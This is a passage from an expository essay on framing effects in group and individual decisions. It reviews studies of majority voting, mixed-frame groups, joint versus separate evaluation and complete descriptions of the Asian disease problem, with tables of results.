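Suppose that 60% of people choose the gamble when they read about deaths and 40% when they read about lives saved. A board of five people picked at random reads one version and votes without discussing it. The board takes the gamble if at least three members favour it. Under the deaths wording, the chances of three, four or five votes for the gamble are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, or about 68% in total. Under the lives-saved wording, the total is about 32%. Majority voting therefore widens the gap between the two wordings from 20 points among individuals to about 37 points among boards.

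If 90% of people gamble under one wording and 70% under the other, the individual gap is again 20 points, but boards of five gamble about 99% and 84% of the time, a gap of only 15 points. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes and for the typical result on the disease problem.

| Individuals choosing the favoured option under each wording | Gap, individuals | Gap, groups of 3 | Gap, groups of 5 | Gap, groups of 11 |
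|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 30 | 37 | 51 |
| 63% and 37% (Many Labs) | 26 points | 38 | 47 | 63 |
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | 19 | 15 | 8 |

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) explain the principle behind these figures in *Bias in Judgment*. Majority rule widens the lead of the more popular choice, especially in larger groups. They compare this to the 1992 American presidential election, in which Clinton's 6-point lead over Bush among voters became a 37-point lead in the electoral college. In a group of five, the gap between two wordings grows if the percentages of individuals choosing an option under each wording both lie between about 24% and 76%. It shrinks if both are above or both below that range, because the group then reaches nearly the same decision under either wording.

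The gap in the last row is smaller in percentage points, but the standardised effect more than doubles, from a d of about 0.7 among individuals to 1.7 among boards of five, because so few boards choose the less popular option. For the same reason, the judges in the vaccine case looked resistant in percentage points but ordinary in d. An organisation that wants the same decision whatever the wording should still care about the percentage points, but the smaller gap doesn't show that groups are better at resisting the wording.

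### How groups turn opinions into a decision

Most boards discuss a decision before voting, and discussion can change which opinion wins. Kerr and colleagues use a model by the psychologist J. H. Davis that gives the probability of each final decision for every way a group's opinions could initially divide. Under simple majority rule, a board that starts divided three to two always adopts the opinion of the three. Research on many kinds of task, including jury verdicts, has found that groups roughly follow this rule when no answer is demonstrably correct.

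Groups that care more about harmony than about the decision may give every option with at least one supporter an equal chance of winning. Under this rule, boards drawn from the population in which 60% gamble under one frame and 40% under the other would gamble about 53% and 47% of the time, so the gap would fall from 20 points to 7. The gap shrinks because the rule ignores how many people hold each view, so the smaller gap is not a good reason to adopt it. Kerr and colleagues report that the rule has described group decisions in only a few rather unusual tasks.

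The more attractive possibility is that one perceptive member will correct the others. On an arithmetic problem, one person with the right answer can often persuade the whole group, because everyone accepts the rules and can check the working. If one person in ten would notice that saving 200 out of 600 means losing 400, about 41% of random groups of five would include at least one such person. If one in five would notice, about 67% would.

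Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009) argue in *From individual preference construction to group decisions* that the disease problem allows this kind of correction because the equivalence of the two descriptions is easy to demonstrate. A member can prove that the document could have been worded differently by pointing out that the sure programme leaves 400 people dead. But this doesn't prove that the board should take the gamble, and the board may go back to deciding by majority.

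A group can also treat an answer as obviously correct because of a value its members share. Kerr and colleagues give the example of American football, where people widely accept that a team should risk losing to win outright rather than settle for a draw. If a board believed just as firmly that one must always try to save everybody, a single supporter of the gamble might win the vote under either wording. The framing effect would then be small, but the board would take the gamble even when it was a bad one.

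For discussion to help, someone who notices the frame also has to mention it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two reasons why group members keep quiet about what they know. They take other people's statements as evidence that they are wrong, and they fear disapproval. A board member who hears four colleagues praise a plan for saving 200 people has both reasons not to bring up the 400 it would not save.

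### Experiments with groups that read one description

Studies comparing groups with individuals have produced conflicting results. In a 1986 experiment, Margaret Neale and colleagues had people answer several problems alone, including a version of the disease problem, and then reconsider them in groups with the same wording. The framing effect was smaller in the groups. Neale and colleagues suggested that discussion directs attention to what matters and away from irrelevant features such as the wording. But the group members had already answered the problems once, and reconsidering them alone might also have reduced the effect.

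Paul Paese, Mary Bieser and Mark Tubbs (1993) used four scenarios and varied whether groups read the same wording their members had read individually. On the disease problem, as Milch and colleagues summarise it, the framing effect grew in groups that reread the same wording, at least when the options described gains, and shrank in groups that read the opposite wording. Results across the four scenarios were mixed enough that Kerr and colleagues list the study in their table as showing no effect of discussion, but describe it in their text as evidence that groups are more susceptible. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment by Timothy McGuire and colleagues (1987) in which discussion amplified framing.

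Milch and colleagues studied existing groups, which is closer to how organisations work. They recruited 34 groups of three from student clubs, laboratories and offices, mostly around Columbia University. In their version of the disease problem, West Nile virus threatened to infect 600 students, and participants chose between two programmes to develop a vaccine. Members of 18 groups decided alone and then met. The other 16 groups read the problem for the first time together. The table shows how many chose the gamble.

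| | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 individuals | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| The 18 groups they formed | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 16 groups new to the problem | 60% | 83% | 23 points |

Milch and colleagues expected groups to show less framing than individuals, and groups new to the problem to show the least, since their members had no earlier answer to defend. They found no significant support for either prediction, but the comparison is very imprecise. The 83% is five groups out of six, and if one of those five had chosen differently, the 23-point gap would have been 7. Across all 34 groups, the gap was about 26 points, with a margin of error of about 30 points, which is compatible with discussion removing the effect or doubling it.

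Most research on groups has few decisions to analyse, so it can easily miss a bias that is still there. Kerr and colleagues point out that an experimenter who sorts 100 people into groups of five has only 20 decisions to analyse.

After deciding alone, people wrote down their reasons. Those who had read the gain wording referred to helping or saving about twice as often as those who had read the loss wording (1.13 times on average, against 0.57). After the same people met in groups, the groups referred to helping or saving about equally often under both wordings, but groups that had read the loss wording still wrote more about illness and death. Discussion removed one trace of the wording from people's explanations but did not change their choices.

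Groups' choices were closely related to whether they mentioned certainty in their written reasons. Nine of the 12 groups that mentioned it chose the sure programme, while 20 of the 22 that didn't took the gamble. Eight of the 18 groups with the gain wording mentioned certainty, compared with four of the 16 with the loss wording. This resembles query theory, in which the wording influences which reasons come to mind, except that here a whole group might miss the same reason. However, the groups wrote their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had reached on other grounds.

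In a second task, the groups chose between a smaller prize now and a larger one in three months. Some considered delaying the immediate prize, and others considered bringing the later one forward. Groups new to this problem were more patient when considering a delay, the reverse of what individuals did. The two versions offered slightly different choices, so this wasn't a strict test of framing. Still, the result suggests that groups may respond to wording in a different way from their members, not just more or less strongly.

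### Groups whose members read different descriptions

Group members who have all read the same document can miss the same things. Yaniv (2011), in *Group diversity and decision quality*, tested whether varying what they read would help. People first considered a choice individually, worded in one of two ways, and then considered the same problem or a related one in a group. In some groups everyone had read the same wording, while others included people who had read different ones.

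Preferences became more extreme and the framing effect grew in the like-framed groups, while preferences converged and the effect fell to zero in the mixed groups. Both kinds of group talked, so discussion alone can't explain why the effect disappeared only in the mixed groups.

Members of a mixed group may compare their documents and discover the trick, but mixing would shrink the gap even if nobody did. Suppose a board of five is drawn from the population in which 60% take the gamble under the deaths wording and 40% under the lives-saved wording. If the board decides by majority rule without discussion, it takes the gamble about 54% of the time when three members have the deaths wording and two have the lives-saved wording, and about 46% of the time when those numbers are reversed. The gap is 8 points, compared with 37 when all five read the same wording. If every group is split evenly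 between the wordings, there is no gap to measure, because all the groups have had the same mixture.

Requiring agreement has a similar effect on individual answers. If a group includes some members who read about deaths and others who read about lives saved, and it has to settle on one choice, they all give the same answer. Comparing members by the wording they first read would then show a framing effect of zero, even if the group had chosen at random.

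In some of Paese and colleagues' groups, members had first chosen under one wording and then read the opposite wording together. Their earlier choices would have pulled the group one way while the new wording pulled it the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's academics also let their answer to one problem influence their answer to the next. If the two biases cancelled out in Paese's groups, the gap between wordings would be small even if no one recognised the frame.

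Mixed groups are still useful, even if their members learn nothing. If an organisation gives each half of a committee a different description of a plan, the plan's author can't swing the decision by choosing the words. But the members may be no better at resisting framing afterwards. Yaniv's result would be stronger evidence of lasting protection if people from mixed groups, later given a new problem alone, had been harder to sway than people from like-framed groups.

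### When opponents offer competing frames

In politics, each side has a strong incentive to challenge the other's description of an issue, so people often hear a rival description without belonging to a mixed group. If hearing it were enough to protect them from framing effects, they wouldn't need group discussion.

Proposals to have AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge also rest on the hope that hearing both sides reduces framing effects. But much of the research on political framing concerns emphasis framing, in which each side stresses different considerations, so a reply may add new information as well as change the wording. For example, a voter who has read that a wind farm will bring jobs learns of a possible harm when she hears that it will endanger migrating birds.

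In the disease problem, an opponent who answers "200 people will be saved" with "400 people will die" adds nothing that readers couldn't work out from the total of 600. The reply could still help, because readers seldom do that subtraction unprompted. But when a rival argument weakens a political frame, the effect combines the benefit of new information with any benefit of hearing the same information in other words. A rival description may therefore help less with the disease problem than a rival argument helps in politics.

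Competing frames can also cancel out without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose one speech moves a voter 10 points towards supporting the wind farm and the reply moves her 10 points back. She seems to have resisted both frames, but a more skilful reply would have moved her back 15, so her opinion still depends on how well each side argues. And if both sides prefer to leave something out, such as the cost of connecting the wind farm to the grid, she won't hear about it from either.

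### Advice from someone people trust

A recommendation from a credible source can narrow the gap between responses to two wordings by giving people something other than the description to rely on. Suppose 63% choose the sure programme under one wording and 37% under the other. If a respected epidemiologist recommends that programme and half of each group follows her advice regardless of wording, the figures rise to about 82% and 69%, and the gap falls from 26 points to 13.

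People may be quite reasonable to follow the epidemiologist's advice, since she probably knows more about epidemics than they do. But following it doesn't make them any better at reading the document, and those who ignore it are as easy to sway as before. Those who follow it also depend on how the problem was described to her. If she formed her view from a report that mentioned only deaths, she may have recommended the gamble, and everyone who trusts her would then be affected by a frame they never saw. Her advice protects them best if she worked from the underlying figures and did not write the description herself, because when the author of a plan also recommends an option, the advice and the wording will normally favor the same one.

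### Talk or a different description?

The group experiments suggest that any benefit comes from seeing a different description rather than from discussion itself. When all members read the same wording, framing effects have been smaller after discussion in some experiments, similar in others and larger in others. If groups simply adopt the majority's choice, a typical framing effect on the disease problem should grow. Groups that encountered both wordings were less affected by framing in experiments by Yaniv and by Paese and colleagues, but it is uncertain whether their members compared the descriptions or whether their opposing preferences merely offset each other.

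A cleaner experiment would separate the effect of reading both descriptions from the effect of group discussion. Some people would read one description and others both, and half of each set would discuss the problem in groups before deciding. Everyone would then answer a new problem alone, in one wording. If people who had only read both descriptions resisted the wording as well as those who had also discussed them, discussion would be unnecessary. If only the people who had discussed the first problem did better on the new one, discussion would have taught them something that reading had not.

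Until someone runs that experiment, a committee has little reason to rely on discussion among members who have all read the same summary. Asking one member to prepare an alternative description before the others form a view takes little effort, and doesn't require her to have the courage to interrupt a discussion already going the other way.

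## Does comparing options side by side help?

A committee that doesn't trust a plan's description can also ask for a second plan to compare it with. The committee then moves from separate evaluation (judging one option alone) to joint evaluation (judging two or more side by side). People often rank the same options differently in the two modes, so a second plan can change the committee's decision even if nobody rewords the first.

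### The two dictionaries

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary for between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and priced each. The others were told the shop had only one dictionary, and priced that one. The average prices in the table come from Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning.

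| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

The $4 difference among students who saw one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The $8 difference in the opposite direction among students who saw both is almost certainly not due to chance, and neither is the reversal between the two groups. Each student priced either one dictionary or both, so no student changed her mind. The reversal also doesn't strictly violate description invariance, because only the students who saw both dictionaries knew that one had twice as many entries as the other.

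Hsee attributes the reversal to evaluability, which is how easily someone can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so those who saw only one dictionary had to judge it mostly by its condition. Students who saw both could tell that one was far more complete, which matters more to most dictionary users than the cover does.

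### What a missing comparison does

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) tested this explanation on a single attribute. They asked 294 students to rate, from 0 to 10, a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam. Some also learned the average score, and others learned the best and worst scores.

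| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Without a benchmark, the best applicant's rating was less than a point above the worst applicant's. Students who knew the average mostly separated applicants above it from those below it. Only students who knew the full range clearly distinguished all four scores.

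A benchmark can even substitute for a second option. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced multi-disc CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Half of them also learned that most players' ratings ran from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| | 5 discs, clearer sound | 20 discs, less clear sound |
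|---|---|---|
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, with range | $222 | $177 |
| Both players, with range | $222 | $186 |

Once students knew the range of sound quality on the market, seeing one player or two made little difference. Among students who saw the 20-disc player alone, one sentence about the market lowered the price they would pay by $79, because they could now tell that its sound was among the worst available. A reader who has to judge a single plan might therefore get much of the benefit of a comparison from a sentence about how similar plans usually turn out.

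### Choosing between job candidates

Nobody knows what a dictionary or a CD player was worth to the students in these experiments. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, used a task in which some choices earned more money than others, so they could test whether joint evaluation leads to better decisions as well as different ones.

First, 180 students did two rounds of either sums or word-search puzzles. Then 554 students acted as employers. They learned each candidate's gender and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. Some employers saw a single candidate who had scored 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman together, one who had scored 9 and one who had scored 10. Employers could pick a candidate they had seen or take someone at random from the pool, and they earned $1 for each correct answer that person had given in the second round.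 First-round scores predicted second-round scores well, but gender didn't.

Employers who saw one candidate at a time favoured men for sums and women for word puzzles. Across the two tasks, they picked the candidate who fitted the stereotype 66% of the time. Employers who saw two candidates picked the one who fitted it 32% of the time and the other 31% of the time, and otherwise took a random person. The change was greatest for sums:

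| | Picked the man who scored 9 | Picked the woman who scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who saw one candidate | 65% | 44% |
| Employers who saw both | 3% | 57% |

Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the below-average candidate in separate evaluation and about 8% did in joint evaluation. Having more options explains only part of that fall, since an employer choosing at random would pick a given candidate half the time in separate evaluation and a third of the time in joint evaluation.

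The result is good evidence that comparison can draw attention to what matters, but weaker evidence that it removes gender bias. Bohnet and colleagues never showed employers a man and a woman with the same score, so employers had an easy reason to choose one candidate. If both had scored 10, employers might have chosen by gender.

The experiment also suggests that a benchmark won't always replace a second option. Employers who saw only the man who scored 9 knew that the average was 10, yet most still picked him over a random draw. They may have expected a man to improve at sums in the second round. When Bohnet and colleagues showed other employers a single candidate's second-round score, which left nothing to predict, they chose men and women about equally often.

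### When comparison makes judgement worse

Joint evaluation, in which people see both versions of a problem together, strengthens some errors but weakens others. *The susceptibility of mental accounting principles to evaluation mode effects* describes five studies of mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on where it came from or what it was for. Joint evaluation weakened two biases. The first is that people are more reluctant to buy a theatre ticket after losing a ticket than after losing the same amount in cash. The second is that they are more willing to make a trip to save $5 on a calculator if it costs $15 than if it costs $125.

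But joint evaluation strengthened a bias in a problem about a basketball game. In the usual version, a snowstorm makes the trip to the game unpleasant, and people expect a fan who paid for his ticket to be more likely to go than one who got it free. The money is gone whether or not he goes, so it isn't a good reason to drive through the snow.

According to the researchers, a comparison lets people check whether the answers they would give to each version on its own make sense. Most people who see both versions of the calculator problem probably accept that $5 is worth the same in each. Many who compare the two fans probably believe that having paid is a good reason to go, so the comparison only makes them apply that belief more firmly. Side-by-side comparison can therefore correct an answer that people would reject on reflection, but not one that follows from a principle they hold.

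In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) argues that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliably better. In separate evaluation, people may ignore something important because they can't judge it. In joint evaluation, they may give too much weight to a difference that will hardly affect them. The students who saw both CD players without the range would pay $24 more for the one with less distortion. The blog Conversable Economist, discussing Sunstein's article, points out that most people have no idea whether they could hear that difference.

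People also compare options when they choose, but usually live with only one of them. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that this leads people to mispredict how they will feel. Someone who compares selling 80 copies of her book with selling 160 expects the larger number to make her much happier, but an author who sells 80 copies doesn't keep comparing that number with 160. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), repeated two of the experiments. In the one about book sales, people who compared the numbers again predicted larger differences in happiness than people who saw only one number. However, FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, records the overall outcome as mixed.

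Comparison may also be a less dependable remedy than the early experiments suggested. Hsee (1998) found that people valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one, but only when they saw one serving. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated this work with 403 people in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. According to their later conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, people who saw only one option valued the smaller one more in every study, with effects from d = 0.32 to 0.99. The evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both was weaker.

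### Comparing options described in the same frame

The disease problem already puts both programmes side by side, and the framing effect appears anyway. The same is true of nearly every experiment on risky-choice framing, because people can't choose between a sure option and a gamble without seeing both.

Evaluability explains why the comparison doesn't help. Seeing options side by side can give people a benchmark they lack, but a student who reads that 200 people will be saved already has one, because she also reads that 600 are at risk. The gamble's outcomes are described as lives saved too, so comparing the programmes shows her how they differ in risk but doesn't prompt her to think about deaths. For that, she would need to see the same programme described in terms of both lives saved and deaths.

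Joint evaluation can do more against attribute framing, where one option is sometimes better under any wording. Suppose a patient reads that 90% of people survive an operation at her local hospital. This may sound reassuring until she reads that 99% survive it at another. If the hospitals had reported deaths instead, she would compare 10% with 1%, so if the hospitals are otherwise alike, she should choose the second one under either wording.

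Even when a patient compares two hospitals side by side, the wording can affect how much she cares about the difference. Suppose the survival rates are 98% and 96%, and the better hospital is three hours away. The survival rates look almost identical, but the death rates are 2% and 4%, which makes the local hospital look twice as dangerous. The difference is two patients in every hundred either way, but a patient who reads the death rates may be more willing to travel. If so, the comparison would enlarge the framing effect, because a patient who saw only the local hospital's figures would have no ratio to react to. Researchers could test this by varying the wording and the number of hospitals in the same experiment.

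A committee should ask for a second option when it can't tell whether the first one's figures are good. If it can judge the figures but distrusts how the author has described them, a second option described the same way is unlikely to help.

### Who chooses the comparison?

Suppose someone writing a flood-defence proposal wants a board to approve Plan P. She knows of two alternatives, Q and R. The figures below are invented.

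| Plan | Cost | Homes protected | Cost per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $10 million | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| Q | $4 million | 1,950 | about $2,050 |
| R | $9.5 million | 900 | about $10,560 |

If she shows the board P beside R, P looks like a bargain because it protects 1,100 more homes for another $500,000, or about $455 each. If she shows P beside Q, P looks like a waste of money because it protects only 50 more homes for another $6 million, or $120,000 each. She can therefore get P approved by leaving out Q, even if she describes every plan accurately and in the same terms.

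The board that sees P and R is right that P is the better plan, but it may be worse off than a board that sees P alone. Members who have compared the two plans are likely to feel that they have already checked whether P is good value, while members who know only that P protects 2,000 homes for $10 million might realise that they have no idea, and ask.

Whoever presents the options can also decide whether to offer a comparison. Hsee advises manufacturers to advertise a product beside its rival if its advantage is hard to judge without a comparison, and by itself if the advantage is easy to judge. In one of his experiments, students considered a programmer who had mediocre grades but had written 70 programs in the language the job required. They would pay him $26,800 a year if they saw only him, and $33,200 if they saw him beside a candidate with excellent grades who had written only 10. According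 to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, Hsee and Leclerc also found that products better than people's usual reference point sell better alone, while worse ones sell better beside another product.

Bohnet and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their own explanation. They suggest that employers may choose better in joint evaluation partly because seeing a high-scoring woman alongside a low-scoring man gives them evidence against the stereotype. They acknowledge in a footnote that this reasoning fails if employers suspect someone of choosing a poor candidate to make the other look good. A board reading an advocate's proposal has reason to suspect this, unlike the employers in the experiment.

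The board can protect itself by having someone other than the author choose the comparison. If it can't commission its own alternatives, it can ask the author for the strongest plan she rejected and why she rejected it, although she may not name Q. It can also compare P's cost per home with the range for recent flood defences elsewhere. The author shouldn't choose those projects either, because she could make $5,000 look cheap by including only the most expensive ones.

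## Does a complete or two-sided description remove the effect?

A board that asks for a second plan described in the same terms still reads about only one side of each plan. It could instead ask the author to describe the other side. Each standard version of the disease problem gives both outcomes of the gamble but only one part of the sure programme's outcome, either the 200 saved or the 400 dead. The two versions therefore differ in which part they give as well as in their verbs. If the writer states both parts, only the difference in verbs remains.

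### What omissions do to a choice

Kühberger and Tanner (2010) left out parts of the gamble's description to see how much each part mattered. They gave 558 people four environmental problems. In one, a kidney disease threatened 12 species of fish, and people chose between saving four species for sure and a gamble with a 1/3 probability of saving all 12 and a 2/3 probability of saving none. Some people read the whole gamble, and others read only one of its two outcomes. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) summarises how often people gambled across the four problems.

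| What people read about the gamble | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 30% | 61% | 31 points |
| Only that all may survive, or that all may die | 52% | 48% | −4 points |
| Only that none may survive, or that none may die | 23% | 78% | 55 points |

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern among 1,119 Chinese participants, and again when they varied the gamble's odds and when they made one option better on average. They suggest that leaving out part of the gamble's description could be an easy way to eliminate or enlarge the framing effect.

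This is a poor way to protect readers because it leaves everyone with less information than before. People who read about survival no longer see that the gamble may save nobody, which is the main argument against it, while people who read about deaths no longer see that it may save everyone, which is the main argument for it. The gap in the middle row closes because these two omissions happen to cancel out.

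### Stating both outcomes in full

DeKay lists eight earlier papers that tested complete descriptions, which cover both parts of both options, and the framing effect typically disappeared in them. But those studies usually had fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions. If 25% of people gamble under one wording and 35% under the other, an experiment with 50 people in each group, each choosing once, will detect the difference only about one time in five. The earlier researchers could easily have missed an effect of that size.

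In *Risky-choice framing effects result partly from mismatched option descriptions in gains and losses*, DeKay and Dou (2024) were the first to raise serious doubts about whether complete descriptions remove the framing effect. They tested 906 people online and 521 students, and still found the effect when the descriptions were complete. However, only 97 participants read complete descriptions, and the researchers always listed the sure option first, which can enlarge framing effects.

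DeKay therefore repeated the experiment in spring 2024 with 1,697 US adults, recruited to match the population in gender, race, region and income, though older people and people without a college education were still underrepresented. Each person chose between a sure option and a gamble in four scenarios: 3,000 people facing a disease, 24,000 acres of crops facing a drought, 7,200 animals facing a wildfire, and $15,000 in an investment. The two options always had the same average outcome and appeared in random order.

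DeKay used either gain or loss wording and described each option by its good part, its bad part, or both, which gave 18 combinations. In the original disease problem, the bad part of the sure programme under gain wording would be "400 people will not be saved", and the good part under loss wording would be "200 people will not die". The table shows how often people gambled.

| Sure option | Gamble | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap |
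|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good part | Good part | 36.7% | 52.2% | 15.5 points |
| Both parts | Good part | 43.9% | 64.2% | 20.3 points |
| Bad part | Good part | 62.0% | 82.3% | 20.3 points |
| Good part | Both parts | 23.8% | 25.5% | 1.7 points |
| Both parts | Both parts | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
| Bad part | Both parts | 35.2% | 47.5% | 12.3 points |
| Good part | Bad part | 11.3% | 20.7% | 9.4 points |
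| Both parts | Bad part | 17.9% | 28.3% | 10.4 points |
| Bad part | Bad part | 20.9% | 29.6% | 8.7 points |

The standard disease problem compares two different rows. People who read "200 people will be saved" beside a fully described gamble are in the fourth row, where 23.8% chose the gamble. People who read "400 people will die" are in the sixth, where 47.5% did. This 23.7-point gap is close to the 26-point gap in Many Labs.

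With complete descriptions, the gap was 9.9 points. DeKay put 477 people in these two groups, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). His margin of error implies a true gap of roughly 5 to 15 points. The approximate *d* falls from 0.59 to 0.26. A complete description therefore removes more than half of the framing effect, about the same proportion as changing the order in which people think of reasons, and requires no extra effort from the reader.

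Nearly all of the reduction in the framing effect came from people who read about losses. Completing the description lowered their rate of gambling from 47.5% to 34.9%, while the rate among people who read about gains barely changed. Neither group chose better or worse, because the options were equally good on average.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much of the standard effect comes from the verb and how much from which part of the outcome is left out. Among people who read "200 people will be saved", 23.8% gambled. Switching to the bad part while still writing about saving raises the figure to 35.2%, and then changing the verb raises it to 47.5%. Changing the verb first raises it only to 25.5%, and switching to the bad part then accounts for the rest. Averaged over the two orders, the choice of part accounts for about 17 percentage points and the verb for about 7. Each group had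 only about 60 people, so this split may be inaccurate, but it suggests that readers should worry more about what is missing than about whether the author wrote "saved" or "die".

Wording can push readers towards a gamble without mentioning deaths. Across versions of the gain wording, the share who gambled ranged from 11.3% to 62.0%. The share was lowest among people who read, in effect, that one programme would save 200 people and the other had a 2/3 chance of saving no one. It was highest among those who read that one programme would fail to save 400 people and the other had a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. This 51-point difference is about as large as the one Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981 by changing the wording from lives saved to deaths.

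### Why some of the effect remains

DeKay's explanation builds on the explicated valence account, an existing theory that people react to whether an option's description is good, bad or mixed. In DeKay and Dou's version, a description scores +1 if it contains only the good part, −1 if only the bad part, and 0 if both. The gamble's predicted attractiveness is its score minus the sure option's score.

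In the standard problem, the gamble includes both parts and scores 0. When the sure programme is described as "200 people will be saved", it scores +1, so the gamble is 1 point lower and people lean towards the sure programme. When it is described as "400 people will die", it scores −1, so the gamble is 1 point higher and people lean towards the gamble. If both options are described completely, both score 0 and the framing effect should disappear. This theory predicted most of DeKay's results well, but it couldn't account for the 9.9 points.

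DeKay suggests that some phrases for bad outcomes sound milder than others. "400 people will not be saved" doesn't sound as bad as "no people will be saved". Similarly, "200 people will not die" doesn't sound as good as "no people will die". He estimated how much milder these phrases would have to be to fit the choices people made. His estimate was −0.23 instead of −1 for "400 people will not be saved", and +0.23 instead of +1 for "200 people will not die".

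Instead of 0, a complete description of the sure programme now scores about +0.39 under gain wording, the average of "200 people will be saved" (+1) and "400 people will not be saved" (−0.23). Under loss wording it scores about −0.39, the average of +0.23 and −1. The gamble still scores 0 under both wordings, because its good and bad outcomes are equally extreme. People should therefore lean towards the sure programme when they read about saving and towards the gamble when they read about dying, but only about 39% as strongly as in the standard problem. The observed gap between the two wordings was 42% of the standard one.

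That close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeKay estimated the scores from the same data and had not registered this version of the theory in advance. The same scores also eliminated the unexplained effect in DeKay and Dou's two earlier samples, which is more convincing. But the theory predicts the same remaining effect in all nine rows of the table, where the gaps range from 1.7 to 20.3 points. Small groups could produce some of that variation. DeKay recommends asking people how good or bad each phrase sounds. Checking whether those ratings predict people's choices would test the theory more directly.

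If DeKay is right, a writer could easily improve on his complete descriptions. They covered both parts of the outcome, but in the vocabulary of either saving or dying, so one half of the sure option was always a negation. The writer could instead say "200 people will live and 400 people will die". Both halves are then plain statements, their scores of +1 and −1 cancel out, and the theory predicts no framing effect. The writer would only have to choose which half to put first. DeKay didn't test this wording.

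His results may not hold for children or for adults in other countries, and some earlier researchers who found no effect with complete descriptions worked outside the United States. All his problems offered one certain option and one all-or-nothing gamble, whereas a real plan may have several moderately likely outcomes. He also warns against drawing conclusions about individuals from a comparison of groups.

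### "Exactly 200" and "at least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that readers who switch choices are sensible, because they take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. DeKay's main results can't rule this out. "At least 200 people will be saved" makes the sure programme better than an exact figure would, and "at least 400 people will not be saved" makes it worse, so the incomplete descriptions get the same scores of +1 and −1 under Mandel's explanation. The two explanations predict different results when a writer makes the numbers precise.

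In a 2014 experiment with 228 people, Mandel made the description of the sure programme more precise by adding the word "exactly". With the usual wording, 58% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly 200" saved or "exactly 400" dying, the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But each group had only about 38 people, and a reduction of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.29).

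In *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" (p < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the word for years in the version he gave his students. Among the 250 students from the two most recent years, 63% chose the sure programme when told it would save exactly 200 people, and 25% chose it when told exactly 400 would die. Mandel welcomed the replication but published a longer reply disputing what it showed.

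In another experiment that supports his view, he gave 147 people a problem about a war-torn region and asked how they had understood the number in the sure option. When the description was incomplete, 64% said they had read the number as "at least" and 30% as "exactly". The framing effect appeared among people who had read it as "at least" but not among those who had read it as "exactly".

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Thirty per cent of 147 people is 44, or about 22 for each wording, and the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. People also reported their interpretation after seeing the choice. Someone who chose the sure programme because "saved" sounded good might decide afterwards she must have taken it to mean at least 200, since that would justify her choice.

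The two experiments are also hard to reconcile. If only the "at least" readers respond to the wording, then adding "exactly" should remove nearly all of the framing effect. It didn't in Simmons and Nelson's larger sample or in Simonsohn's classes. DeKay's complete descriptions aren't ambiguous either, since 200 and 400 already account for all 600 people, yet a gap between the frames remained. Some readers probably take "200" to mean at least 200, and this may enlarge the effect, but it can't be the whole explanation.

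In *Framing effects are robust to linguistic disambiguation*, Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) tried to remove the ambiguity by training readers instead of changing the text. They taught participants to fill in what an option left out, so that they would read "200 people will be saved" as also meaning that 400 would not. Framing effects persisted after this training. The effect still grew or vanished depending on which part of the gamble the experimenters printed, even though participants had learned what the missing part was.

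So it seems to matter whether the missing half is in front of readers when they choose, and it isn't enough for them to know it. (Similarly, in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) found that among people who are good with numbers, wording had less influence on ratings of the sure option alone but still influenced choices.) This is a reason to improve the document before training the reader, though no single experiment has compared training readers to fill in the gaps with printing the complete description.

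### Showing one person both versions

A writer can also present the whole choice in both wordings. This would help most if readers who compare the versions agree that they describe the same thing. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, checked whether they do. She gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems on a computer, never showing the two versions of a pair consecutively. She then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way or differently.

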